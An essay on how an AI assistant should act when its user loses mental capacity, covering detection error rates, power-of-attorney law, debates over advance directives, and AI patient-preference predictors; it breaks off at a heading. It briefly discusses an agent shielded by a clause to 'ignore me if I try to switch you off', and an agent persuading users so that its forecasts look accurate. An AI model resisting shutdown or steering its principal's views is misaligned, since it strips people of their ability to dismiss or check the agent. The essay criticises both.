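Absence is easier to detect than decline. Google's Inactive Account Manager, introduced in 2013, lets an account holder choose a period of inactivity, from three to 18 months. Before the period ends, Google tries to reach her by text message and email. If she doesn't respond, it notifies up to ten people she has chosen and shares any data she has selected for them. She can also have it delete the account. This is a good model for an assistant because the account holder decides in advance who is notified and what they receive.

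A timer only detects that an account has gone unused, though. The user could be in a coma, in prison, or using another email service, and three months is far too long to wait after a stroke. The timer will never go off for someone with dementia who checks her email every morning. If an assistant's own sign-ins counted as activity, a dead user's account might also look active for years. A useful timer would have to count only things the user does herself, such as unlocking her phone or answering a question. It could then be set to days rather than months, though a long holiday would cause a false alarm.

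### Why most alarms would be wrong

Suppose that 2% of an assistant's users lose capacity in a year. A detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent for 95% of everyone else (its specificity). That is much better than anything in the studies of Alexa recordings and chatbot interviews. Among 10,000 users, the results would look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
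|---|---|---|---|
| Lost capacity | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Kept capacity | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms are right, or about 27%:

(0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 0.27

People who have kept their capacity outnumber those who have lost it by 49 to one, so a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. Specificity would have to be about 99.8% for 90% of alarms to be right at the same sensitivity.

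Real models show the same effect. *Construction of a classification model for dementia among Brazilian adults* reports a model with 71% sensitivity and 70% specificity, but only 20% of its alarms were right. In *Development of machine learning models for prediction of current and future dementia*, up to 85% of a model's alarms were right on test data in which the researchers had artificially raised the share of dementia cases. On the original data, the proportion of correct alarms was low. A provider that advertised the 85% figure would mislead customers about how likely an alarm is to be right.

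An assistant would also check repeatedly. If it ran the example's test every month and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 46% of users who had kept their capacity at least once within a year. In practice, errors would probably cluster in the same people, so fewer users would get false alarms, but some would get them repeatedly.

A second check that is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors would confirm 162 of the 180 true alarms and only about 25 of the 490 false ones, so about 87% of the confirmed alarms would be right. It would also miss 18 more cases. The errors must be independent for this to work. Running the same software over the same messages again wouldn't achieve that, but a friend's visit or a doctor's examination might. An alarm should therefore start a check but not transfer power to anyone.

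### Whom to tell, and who confirms

An agent that suspects a user can no longer supervise it should raise the concern with her first. She is probably fine. If she is giving more to an animal charity, for example, she may have just sold her car and have the money. But her answer can't always settle the matter, because people in early decline often become overconfident about their finances, as Nicholas told Whittaker.

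The assistant should next alert someone the user chose while she was well. Nicholas recommends naming a trusted contact on financial accounts, but warns families against granting unrestricted access. The contact only needs to know that somebody should look in on her, and doesn't need to read her messages. If the user named nobody, the assistant should be very reluctant to pick a relative itself, because that relative would learn that she may no longer notice what happens to her savings. Ruth named nobody, and both of the obvious candidates are asking for her money.

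The long warning period is a strong reason for an assistant to look for signs of decline, since families and doctors often miss them. But the customers in Trendl and colleagues' study had agreed to the use of anonymised data for research, which does not imply consent for the bank to phone a relative. Some older people will accept closer monitoring when asked. Wild, Marcoe and colleagues (2020), in *Aging and Financial Capacity*, enrolled 73 in a 12-month programme that tracked their accounts and generated alerts for unusual transactions. The fairest arrangement is to ask the user during set-up whether she wants monitoring and whom to contact. If she never answered, the assistant should raise any concerns only with her.

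People outside the provider should confirm that the principal can no longer supervise, because the provider might lose a paying customer if that is so. In England, according to Mind, friends and family can assess capacity for everyday decisions, while harder ones may need a health professional. Under the American Act, the person the principal named would confirm it, or failing that, the doctor, lawyer or official specified in section 109. Whoever confirms it should record which decisions the finding covers and when someone will reassess it. The English Act already requires anyone deciding for a person without capacity to consider whether she is likely to regain it, and when.

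### Too late or too soon

Late detection can lead to large financial losses. *Late-Onset Erotomanic Delusions, Cognitive Impairment, and Ventriculomegaly in an Older Adult* describes a former financial consultant with graduate training in economics who sold his home and transferred roughly $200,000 while he held a fixed romantic delusion. Nobody assessed his capacity at the time, and the records were not enough to determine it afterwards. Most losses are much smaller. Nicholas and colleagues estimated that penalties and interest on late payments cost households $383 to $670 over the four years before a diagnosis, but they had no access to bank or brokerage accounts, where signs of exploitation might appear.

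The harm of wrongly taking control away is harder to estimate. Kernisan's patient ended up living somewhere she didn't want to be because of an assessment made when she was probably at her worst. If every alarm in the example transferred control, 490 people would lose it wrongly and 180 would gain protection. That would be worthwhile only if leaving one person without capacity in charge did at least about 2.7 times as much harm as taking control from one capable person. That might be true when someone is about to sell a house, but it plainly isn't when the worst likely error is a late card payment.

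Checking first mostly avoids this tradeoff, because an unnecessary phone call does little harm. It works less well for a large, irreversible payment, since the money may be gone before anyone answers. The assistant therefore needs a rule for what to do while it waits.

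## Earlier wishes, present protests and best interests

A rule for the waiting period, or for the years after it, has to specify whose view of Ruth's life the agent should follow. It could be the view she held while she was well, the view she expresses now, or another person's view of what is good for her. These views usually agree, as they do about paying the electricity bill, but they conflict in two further episodes of Ruth's life.

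In one episode, Ruth needs full-time care at $10,000 a month. Her $180,000 will last 18 months, and after that only the sale of her house can pay for her care. Years earlier she told the assistant never to sell the house, though she no longer mentions it. In the other, a few weeks after the stroke, Ruth can talk again but is confused. For two years the assistant has sent her daughter $400 a month, as Ruth instructed. Ruth is now upset about the payments and tells the assistant to stop them, but she gives a different reason each time her neighbour asks why.

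### Three standards for deciding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two legal standards for deciding on behalf of someone without capacity. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate decides as the person would have. Under best interests, the surrogate decides by what is good for her, which in practice often means general goods such as comfort and freedom from pain. Precedent autonomy is the stronger claim that a competent person's decision about her later treatment binds the people who look after her then.

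Suppose a surrogate has to pick a care home for a woman who can no longer choose one herself. If she once wrote down which home she wanted, the surrogate can respect that decision by choosing it. If the surrogate picks a small home because she always disliked crowds, he is inferring what she would have decided. If he picks the home with the best nurses, he is applying the best-interests standard. The orthodox legal view prefers these approaches in that order because it ranks respect for a person's autonomy above concern for her welfare.

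The 2006 American power of attorney act applies a similar order to agents who handle money. Section 114(a) requires an agent to follow "the principal's reasonable expectations to the extent actually known by the agent", and otherwise to act in her best interest. NCCUSL put expectations first because it thought substituted judgment better protects the self-determination of someone who has lost capacity. A power of attorney can alter the agent's duties of loyalty and care, but it can't remove the section 114(a) duty. The word "reasonable" presumably lets an agent set aside a wild demand. The principal doesn't have to write her expectations down, though NCCUSL advised doing so if they might conflict with an objective view of her interests.

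For inheritance, the Act instead puts the principal's best interest first. Under section 114(b)(6), an agent must try to preserve her estate plan only if doing so is consistent with her best interest, including her need for maintenance. In English law, the Mental Capacity Act requires whoever decides for a person to act in her best interests, and to consider her past and present wishes when working out what those interests are.

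An AI assistant owes none of the American duties, because it isn't a person under the Act, but it can change what those duties require of a human agent. If Ruth's daughter holds a durable power of attorney and the assistant shows her the old instruction about the house, she "actually" knows of it and has to take it into account. How accurately anyone can reconstruct wishes that Ruth never stated is a separate problem.

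### Dworkin's argument for the earlier self

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of earlier wishes in his book *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discussed Margo, a middle-aged woman with advancing dementia who was sociable and plainly enjoyed her days. He supposed that she had signed a directive, while competent, refusing treatment that would prolong her life in that state. Cases like hers are possible because Alzheimer's disease can progress slowly and last for years, as *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* points out, though not every dementia does. If Margo caught a treatable infection, Dworkin thought her doctors should follow the directive and let her die. The Stanford Encyclopedia and Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, both set out his reasoning, which has these steps:

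1. People have experiential interests, which are interests in how life feels, such as enjoying a meal. They also have critical interests, which are interests in having the things they value come about.
2. A critical interest doesn't depend on experiencing its satisfaction. If a sailor cared about his wooden boat, preserving it after his death still serves him.
3. The interests that a person has defined for herself through her own values are her most important ones.
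4. Margo is still the same person. She can no longer form critical interests, but those she formed earlier remain hers.
5. Following the directive is therefore in her best interests, taking her life as a whole.
6. The directive was also an exercise of autonomy, and she has since lost the capacity she would need to countermand it.
7. Her doctors should therefore follow it, even though she is happy and shows no wish to die.

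Steps 5 and 6 support the conclusion separately, one through Margo's welfare and the other through her autonomy. A critic has to answer both.

The welfare argument is easier to resist. The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins, whose view Byers describes, argues that nothing is good for a person unless, at the time, it improves her experience or she values it. Leaving Margo's infection untreated meets neither condition. The same principle implies that preserving a dead sailor's boat does him no good, which many people already believe. Byers also objects that Dworkin's argument relies heavily on treating the contentment of people with dementia as worth very little.

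Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, had already worked out the autonomy argument, starting from why anyone should respect another person's bad decisions. He rejected the common answer that people know their own interests best, because a free society lets people smoke even when they themselves think smoking is bad for them. He held that autonomy makes each person responsible for shaping a life around her own values, whether or not she does it well. Someone who cares about the shape of her life will care how it ends, so her authority has to extend to the time when she can no longer exercise it.

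Dworkin tested this on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If the man needs blood after an accident and begs for it while of sound mind, Dworkin would give it to him, because he has made a new decision. If the accident has also deranged him, and he will recover and be appalled if he gets the blood, Dworkin would withhold it. The deranged man has lost the ability to change his earlier decision, so that decision stands. The prospect of regret can't explain the difference, since Dworkin would give the blood to a man of sound mind even if he was sure to regret it the next day.

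Dworkin limited the argument to people who had made an actual decision that contemplated their present circumstances, and who have since lost the general ability to live by a coherent set of values. In his view, a guess about what a person would have chosen, however well it fits her character, is only evidence of her best interests. A woman with mild dementia whose choices are fairly stable keeps her right to decide, even if she struggles with some complicated matters. He conceded that people might find it inhumane to refuse a patient who pleads for life, but insisted that granting the plea would violate the patient's autonomy.

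### What the earlier self could not foresee

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, doubts that people can make good decisions about a condition they have never experienced. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) cites research showing that people often overestimate how much illness and injury will damage their well-being. Many people adapt after becoming disabled. Someone who writes that she would rather die than live with dementia may therefore be wrong about what living with it is like, and better information would only partly correct the mistake.

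Dresser's other objection, made in 1986, is that a surrogate's decision can affect only the patient's present and future, so there is no point in serving interests the patient no longer has. Dworkin answers with the example of the sailor's boat, but it shows at most that some past interests can still be satisfied, not that they should outweigh the present interests of a woman who is enjoying herself.

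In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argued that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In 2018 she still argued for limiting directives rather than abolishing them.

The forecasting objection is much stronger for medical decisions than for financial ones. Ruth may have misjudged what a care home would feel like, but her wish to leave her daughter the house doesn't have to depend on any prediction about her own experience.

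### Whether people with dementia still have values

Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, disputes step 4 of Dworkin's argument. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, she argues that many people with dementia can still form critical interests, and that they keep the part of autonomy that matters. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines holding values with acting on them, and dementia can leave someone able to hold values but unable to act on them. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's, for example, may still believe firmly in helping others but be too forgetful to work out how. Jaworska thinks the woman's values should guide decisions about her, and her surrogate should supply the means.

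Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, quote Jaworska's three marks of valuing something: the person thinks she is right to want it, her self-worth is tied up with getting it, and its importance to her doesn't depend on how she will feel. Craving a biscuit meets none of these, while wanting a grandchild to finish school could meet all three. Jaworska also argued that Alzheimer's reaches the parts of the brain that handle memory, language and abstract thought well before the parts most likely to affect valuing.

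Seana Shiffrin, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, thinks it matters that a person can control her experience through her own choices, even if they express no deep values. *The ability to value* (2025) is more demanding, requiring that a person have values and be able to access them, reason with them and act on the result. Jaworska's standard seems better suited to someone with a helper, because help can make up for poor planning but can't give a person something to care about. An AI assistant could provide much of that help by reminding Ruth of the facts and carrying out the steps. But if it does all the reasoning, it may also reach the conclusion for her.

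### Whether she is still the same person

Another objection is that the person who signed the directive no longer exists. On psychological accounts of personal identity, a person survives only while enough of her memories and character traits connect her to her earlier self. If severe dementia breaks those connections, the directive lets one person control another's life. Dworkin admitted that many of his arguments would fail if identity did not survive dementia, though he believed it did.

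David DeGrazia replies that human beings may not be essentially persons. On his own account, as Byers describes it, each of us is a human animal, and the same animal persists through dementia. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defend the earlier self's wishes even if she and the later patient are not the same individual. They suggest that she holds something like a property right over a successor who is no longer a person, much as people have a say over their own corpses. Such a right is hard to accept when the successor is conscious and likes gardening.

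An agent with access to Ruth's bank account has a more practical reason to reject the objection that she is now a different person. If she were, she would have no claim on the earlier Ruth's house or savings, and her daughter's power of attorney would have ended when the earlier Ruth ceased to exist. An agent that treats Ruth as the same person when it spends her money must also do so when it reads her instructions.

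Jeff McMahan's more modest version avoids this reply. He accepts that the same individual survives, but argues that her concern for her own future should weaken as her psychological connections to it weaken. That could reduce the weight of a very old instruction from someone who now has severe dementia. The argument makes little difference in Ruth's case a few weeks after her stroke, when she is muddled but still knows who she is and who her daughter is.

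### When a person without capacity says no

Ruth is protesting, which Margo never did. The law's usual answer is that Ruth lacks capacity for the decision, but that doesn't explain what to do about her protest. Doctors and researchers call it assent or dissent when someone who can't give legally valid consent, often a child, agrees or refuses. A surrogate must still give permission if the person assents, and treatment or research can sometimes go ahead despite dissent. The 2006 American Act doesn't help much, because section 110 sets no test of how much capacity a principal needs to revoke an agent's authority.

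Even Dworkin thought present dissent could matter. Opposing a person with dementia may agitate her so much that it does more harm than letting her make a bad decision. Her protest may also be accurate, since a confused woman who insists that someone is taking her money is sometimes right. Navin (2022) goes further and argues that some patients with limited capacity may have a moral right to refuse treatment even if refusal will probably lead to serious debility or death.

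Bromwich and Millum describe competence more exactly by splitting it into two rights. One is the power to change what others may do to you or your property, as when you consent to an operation or sell a bicycle. They think anyone who can value things has this power. The other is a claim against others overriding your decision for your own good. Having this claim requires being able to take responsibility for the decision, which demands much more reasoning.

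Their example is Medhi, who has moderate dementia and has given blood for years. He can't remember how giving blood differs from giving plasma for long enough to compare them, but he knows that he wants to give blood, and no one has a good reason to stop him. He also has leukaemia and wants to join an early trial of a toxic drug, which he wrongly believes will cure him. Someone else should help decide whether he joins the trial. The same reasoning explains why a shopkeeper may sell an eight-year-old a toy for $10.99 but should refuse to sell her an $8,000 gaming system, even if the savings are hers.

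Buchanan and Brock would instead set a higher standard of competence for riskier decisions. Bromwich and Millum reply that danger doesn't make a decision harder to understand. A patient may understand that surgery will save her life but not understand the small risks of an extra X-ray. They argue that a serious risk gives other people a reason to intervene but doesn't change what the patient is able to do.

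### Instructions to ignore later protests

A principal can try to settle the conflict beforehand by telling her agent to ignore her if she objects later. This is called a Ulysses clause, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely, and ordered them not to release him whatever he said. People with recurring mental illness use such clauses to arrange treatment they expect to refuse during an episode. Washington State, for example, lets people who make a mental health directive choose whether they can revoke it while incapacitated.

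These clauses work best for a person who has been through an episode before and will recover from the next one. She knows what she is refusing, and afterwards she can say whether she is glad the doctors held her to her instruction. A person planning for late-stage dementia has not experienced it before, and she will not recover to say whether she approves of the instruction she gave.

When money is involved, what a Ulysses clause says matters a great deal. A clause such as "Don't let me send money to anyone who phones, even if I insist" is narrow, and obeying it does little harm. It is dangerous for a clause to say "Ignore me if I try to switch you off", particularly if the provider wrote it into the standard terms, because it removes the principal's last way to escape a bad agent. A Ulysses clause should name the act it covers and show that the principal expected to protest, and it should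 never protect the agent from dismissal.

### Supported decisions and Article 12

In supported decision-making, a helper explains the choices and their likely results, and the person decides. The patient is still in charge, as Pope (2023) puts it. In substitute decision-making, somebody else decides for her. Bromwich and Millum favour support because people benefit more from their decisions when those decisions reflect their values, and a helper can make that more likely.

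Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, turned this preference into a dispute about international law. It recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, and requires states to give these people the support they need to exercise it. Legal capacity means holding rights and being able to use them, for instance by signing a contract. It differs from mental capacity, which the English test assesses. The article also requires any measure affecting how people exercise legal capacity to respect their "rights, will and preferences".

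In a 2014 general comment on Article 12, the UN committee that monitors the convention said that poor mental capacity never justifies denying someone legal capacity, and that states must replace substitute decision-making with support. It also said that if nobody can determine what a person wants, even after significant efforts, her helpers should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on her best interests.

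Opponents point out that Article 12 doesn't expressly ban substitute decisions. It also requires that measures be proportionate, last for the shortest time possible and be reviewed regularly, and these safeguards make most sense if someone may sometimes decide for another person. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, both declared that they understood it to permit substitute decisions in some circumstances. The United States signed the convention but has never ratified it, so it doesn't bind Ruth's state. Britain ratified it and still uses a best-interests test.

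For someone in a coma, the two sides differ less than they seem to, because the best interpretation of her will and preferences is much like substituted judgment. The committee also accepts advance planning as a form of support, so it mainly objects to guardians whom courts impose. But it objects to using a finding of mental incapacity to bring an advance directive into force, which is how springing powers normally work. Its phrase "will and preferences" doesn't show which should prevail if Ruth's settled will is to help her daughter but her preference today is to stop.

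### Ruth's house

Under a pure best-interests test, the daughter would sell the house as soon as Ruth's care required it. Section 114(a) instead requires her to begin with what Ruth expected. If Ruth gave the instruction because a developer kept pestering her, she probably wasn't thinking about nursing fees, and a sale is compatible with the instruction. If she said she would rather have a shared room in the cheapest home than lose the house, she did address this choice, and the daughter should keep the house if that expectation is reasonable. But an agent can call almost any expensive wish unreasonable. The daughter may also inherit the house, which would give her a reason to call the wish reasonable.

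Dworkin's 1986 article describes a similar case, in which a man directs that his property go to charity instead of paying for his care. On Dworkin's account, autonomy requires the man's carers to respect that decision. Ruth's instruction would have the same force only if she gave it with her later care in mind. If she did not, Dworkin would turn to her best interests, with her attachment to the house as part of the evidence. The argument from autonomy becomes very hard to accept if following her instruction causes pain or neglect that Ruth feels every day.

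Dresser's reasoning favours selling if the care would make Ruth's life noticeably better. It deals less well with a wish that wasn't about her own comfort, such as keeping the house in the family. On Jaworska's view, someone should first find out whether the house still matters to Ruth, since her silence may only mean that nobody has asked. If it does matter, the daughter could try renting it out or borrowing against it. But Ruth may value both the house and good care, and Jaworska's account offers no simple way to choose. Bromwich and Millum would let others override even a present refusal to sell if keeping the house would seriously harm Ruth. Their approach depends on someone weighing that harm fairly. Under the UN committee's reading of Article 12, the daughter would need the best interpretation of Ruth's wishes, which depends on what Ruth meant by "never".

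The daughter should therefore be free to sell unless Ruth clearly chose the house over her care, and even then she shouldn't leave Ruth in pain to honour that choice. The assistant should give her Ruth's exact words, with the date and whatever prompted them. Enforcing "never" as a fixed rule would give an offhand remark more authority than even Dworkin would.

### Ruth's payments to her daughter

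Ruth's protest against the monthly payments is current evidence of her wishes, and following her earlier instruction to make them costs her money. Substituted judgment probably favours continuing to pay, because Ruth helped her daughter for two years and her reasons for stopping are inconsistent. But the person reconstructing Ruth's wishes may be the daughter who receives the money. NCCUSL warned that an agent who invests the principal's money in the agent's own business may look disloyal unless there is clear evidence that the principal wanted this. Payments to the agent herself raise the same suspicion.

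By Dworkin's own test, Ruth's decision to pay wasn't an exercise of precedent autonomy, although it was her only competent decision and so his view seems to favour paying too. She made it knowing that she could cancel at any time, and she never decided what should happen if she became confused. Dworkin would therefore have to consider her best interests, and her distress counts against paying. A Ulysses clause would change the answer, and the assistant would then keep paying even while she begged it to stop.

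Dresser's focus on Ruth's present life supports stopping the payments, because they upset her and do nothing for her comfort. But her suspicion may be gone by Thursday, and the agent will have ended a two-year commitment because of one bad afternoon. On Jaworska's view, the answer depends on why Ruth is protesting. She is expressing a value if she believes her daughter should support herself, but a delusion if she thinks her daughter is an impostor. Her reasons keep changing but her wish has not, so somebody needs to sit with her and find out, which an assistant reading her messages is badly placed to do. The UN committee's reading would also start with that conversation, though it wouldn't settle a conflict between her lasting will and her present preference.

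Bromwich and Millum's distinction is the most helpful in deciding this case. Other people may sometimes override Ruth for her own good, but the payments are for her daughter's good. If Ruth can still value things, she can withdraw a gift, and paternalism gives no reason to continue it. The daughter may depend on the money for her rent, which deserves consideration, but receiving one gift doesn't give her a right to the next.

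The assistant should pause the payments while someone other than the daughter talks to Ruth. A delayed payment can still be made next month, but money the daughter has spent may not be recoverable. For the same reason, the assistant should give more weight to Ruth's objection to a payment from her account than to her request for one. If she were equally confused and told it to send $4,000 to a man who had just phoned, it should refuse.

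## Predicting what the principal would have wanted

Someone can ask Ruth why she wants the payments to her daughter stopped, but in the days after her stroke she couldn't speak. If a patient left no instruction that covers a decision, whoever applies substituted judgment has to guess what she would have chosen. Families have long made these guesses, and researchers have tested how accurate those guesses are. More recently, researchers have begun testing language models on the same task.

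### How often families guess right

In a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues, the source of the standard figure, surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices 68% of the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that the studies relied on hypothetical situations because an unconscious patient can't say whether a guess was right. Researchers described a situation, such as a coma after a major stroke, asked the patient which treatments she would want, and separately asked her surrogate to predict her answers. The review covered 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment to save or sustain life, so the result is a poor guide to how well surrogates predict financial choices, such as what a parent would pay a roofer.

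Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't significantly improve accuracy, according to a summary of the review in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*. Research on dementia and similar conditions is less consistent. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. In a 1994 study it covers, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate on average. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that such discussions make surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know" without making them more accurate.

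Surrogates can be right most of the time because most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs of patients and surrogates on stroke treatment. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who answered "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it, and patients with unusual wishes are the ones who most need an accurate surrogate. Across all the scenarios, surrogates and patients agreed 76.5% of the time. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance, and it ranged from 0.18 down to −0.02.

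Well-meaning surrogates often misjudge what a patient would want. Those in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed that they should follow their partner's wishes, but they couldn't entirely put their own aside, and some of their errors may reflect their own attitude to risk. In dementia cases, surrogates' assumptions about quality of life also seem to affect what they recommend, according to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026). About 30% of patients change their minds unpredictably, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, so even a perfect record of what someone wanted two years ago would sometimes be out of date.

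### Predictors based on groups and on individuals

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and record characteristics such as age, religion, education and marital status. A statistical model would then find which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost capacity, her doctors would enter her details and get the probability that she would want a given treatment.

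Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the result. It could simply inform the discussion between doctors and the surrogate. It could be a "weak default", which doctors follow unless the surrogate objects, or a "strong default", which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values.

Critics objected that such a forecast has nothing to do with the patient's own reasons. Two widows of the same age, schooling and religion would get the same answer even if one had spent her life campaigning for the right to refuse treatment. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, the P4, which nobody had yet built. Developers would further train an existing language model on the patient's own emails, blog posts and health records, and perhaps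 on her answers to questions designed to bring out her values. The surrogate could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what the patient would want.

The proposal drew more than fifteen published responses, and Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to them at length in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. One worry is that the model might fall back on the most common views in its original training data, even when the patient held the opposite view. They reply that whether this happens depends on how developers do the additional training, and that only testing can settle it. That is fair, but an average accuracy score could hide the problem, because a model that always gives the common answer will be right about most people.

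Critics also doubt that social media posts show what people really value, since people edit themselves for an audience. Earp and colleagues point out that people also edit themselves when a doctor asks about their end-of-life wishes. They would let patients choose in advance which data the model may use, and would run the model on a local computer to protect patients' privacy.

A philosophical objection is that respecting someone means understanding her reasons, which a language model can't do. Earp and colleagues answer that it helps to know whether a patient wants treatment even if nobody knows why. They add that a model can offer reasons for people to check. In their example, the model finds a 1990 email from a man called John about a friend's father who couldn't communicate after a stroke. John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. Finding the email might be the most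 useful thing the system does, because John's family can read it, remember what was going on in 1990 and decide how much it matters without having to trust the model's forecast.

Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can fully validate a predictor. The patient may have left no record of what she thought, and nobody can ask her while she is incapacitated or after she dies. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. As they rightly say, the same is true of every human surrogate. Their best available test is to ask competent people, ideally including some who are close to losing capacity, what they would choose and compare their answers with the predictions.

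An accurate prediction can also reflect a patient's mistrust of doctors. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this to both cultural differences and historical mistrust. A model that learned this pattern might correctly predict that a patient would choose resuscitation, even if she would choose it only because she didn't trust her doctors. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had acted as surrogates supported using predictors, but some feared that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care or that the predictors would be biased against minority groups.

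### Tests against stated choices

Two of the P4's critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, helped build the first working predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. The best of its three models was right 70.6% of the time, and all three were more accurate than the participants' own partners. The models were trained on survey answers, unlike a language model trained on a person's writing, and they predicted only this one decision.

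Language models have had similar scores. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, sample answers from 50 simulated cancer patients and asked it to predict their other choices. Each question had two options, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 was right 53% of the time after five sample answers and about 70% after 28. In a later study of kidney offers, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, its accuracy rose from 75.5% with one earlier choice to 80.0% with five. The 605 patients in that study were also simulated, using a statistical model of real patients' answers, and real people probably choose less consistently.

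Language models did worse at predicting individual people's moral choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave them 20 of a person's decisions about kidney allocation and asked them to predict the person's others. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time when respondents had to choose, so the examples contained the necessary information and the language models failed to use it. Newer models may do better.

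Some of the most impressive figures compare a model's accuracy with people's own consistency. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a model personalised with interview data predicted people's attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) appears to describe the same study, but it reports a different measure: the model reached 86% of participants' own consistency when they answered the same questions twice. In another dataset the paper describes, the models were right 71.7% of the time, which was 87.7% of the human benchmark, so the benchmark must have been about 82%. People's inconsistency limits how accurate any predictor can be, but a family relying on the forecast still gets the wrong answer more than one time in four.

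### What happened when people trained their own agent

The closest test of an AI agent standing in for its user is a Singapore study, *Words to Describe What I’m Feeling* (2026). Sim, Foong and colleagues built a prototype called ACPAgent and asked 15 people, aged 41 to 68, to train it to stand in for them in decisions about resuscitation. Six of the participants could not name anyone they trusted to make these decisions for them.

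Participants first chose the activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated how they would trade a longer life against pain and cost. They then worked through five scenarios:

1. a sudden but treatable illness, such as an infection
2. incurable cancer, with one to two years to live and fairly good health for now
3. being bedbound after chemotherapy
4. long dependency in a nursing home, with worries about money
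5. reduced consciousness with weeks to live, while relatives disagree about CPR.

In each scenario, the participant decided for or against CPR before seeing the agent's recommendation and its reasons. She then reported whether she agreed, and she could also give the agent feedback. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers put her preferences and her answers from the latest round into the agent's instructions for the next round, without retraining the model.

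Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the page for a Singapore project to develop a P4, cites this figure as an early result. But Sim and colleagues also published each pair of choices, and those give a lower figure:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and participant made the same choice | 56 | 74.7% |
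| Opposite choices, but the participant then agreed with the agent | 9 | 12.0% |
| Opposite choices, and the participant still disagreed | 10 | 13.3% |

The right figure for the agent's predictive accuracy is 74.7%, or 56 of the 75 choices. Even that overstates the agent's ability to predict individual choices, because a rule that gave every participant the majority's answer to each scenario would have matched 53, although nobody could have known the majority's answers in advance. In 13 of the 19 mismatches, the agent recommended CPR to someone who had just refused it.

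The agent also seems mostly to have repeated each participant's last answer. From the second scenario onwards, its recommendation matched the participant's previous answer in 57 of 60 cases. Participants changed their answer from one scenario to the next 17 times, and the agent predicted two of those changes. This isn't surprising, since the instructions for each round included the previous answer. One participant said the agent "just followed what I want". But an agent acting for someone in a coma needs to detect when her circumstances have changed enough that her last answer no longer applies.

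The nine cases in which people came to agree with the agent are harder to interpret. Sim and colleagues concluded that the agent's recommendations had influenced participants' positions. This influence may have been good for them. A doctor's explanation can also change a patient's mind, and a competent patient is entitled to adopt the new view. One woman said the agent gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". Another participant complained that it was too agreeable and should have challenged him more.

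If a principal agrees with an agent only after hearing its case, her agreement can't show that the agent predicted correctly, because the agent may have persuaded her. Had she been unable to answer, she couldn't have been persuaded, and each of the nine recommendations would have been the opposite of what she had just chosen. The agent's reasons, which were good enough to convince her, might well convince her daughter too. An assistant could also talk its user into a view earlier, while she is well. Its records will later show that she held that view, and its forecast will look accurate.

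The conditions were also unusually favourable, because every participant was competent and had stated her preferences within the same session. Ruth's assistant might have to rely on remarks she made years ago about something else. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simplified and that presenting the agent as personalised may have increased trust. A newer model would probably predict better than GPT-4o, but it might also be more persuasive, so reported agreement would remain a poor measure of its accuracy.

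### Appointing a chatbot as health-care agent

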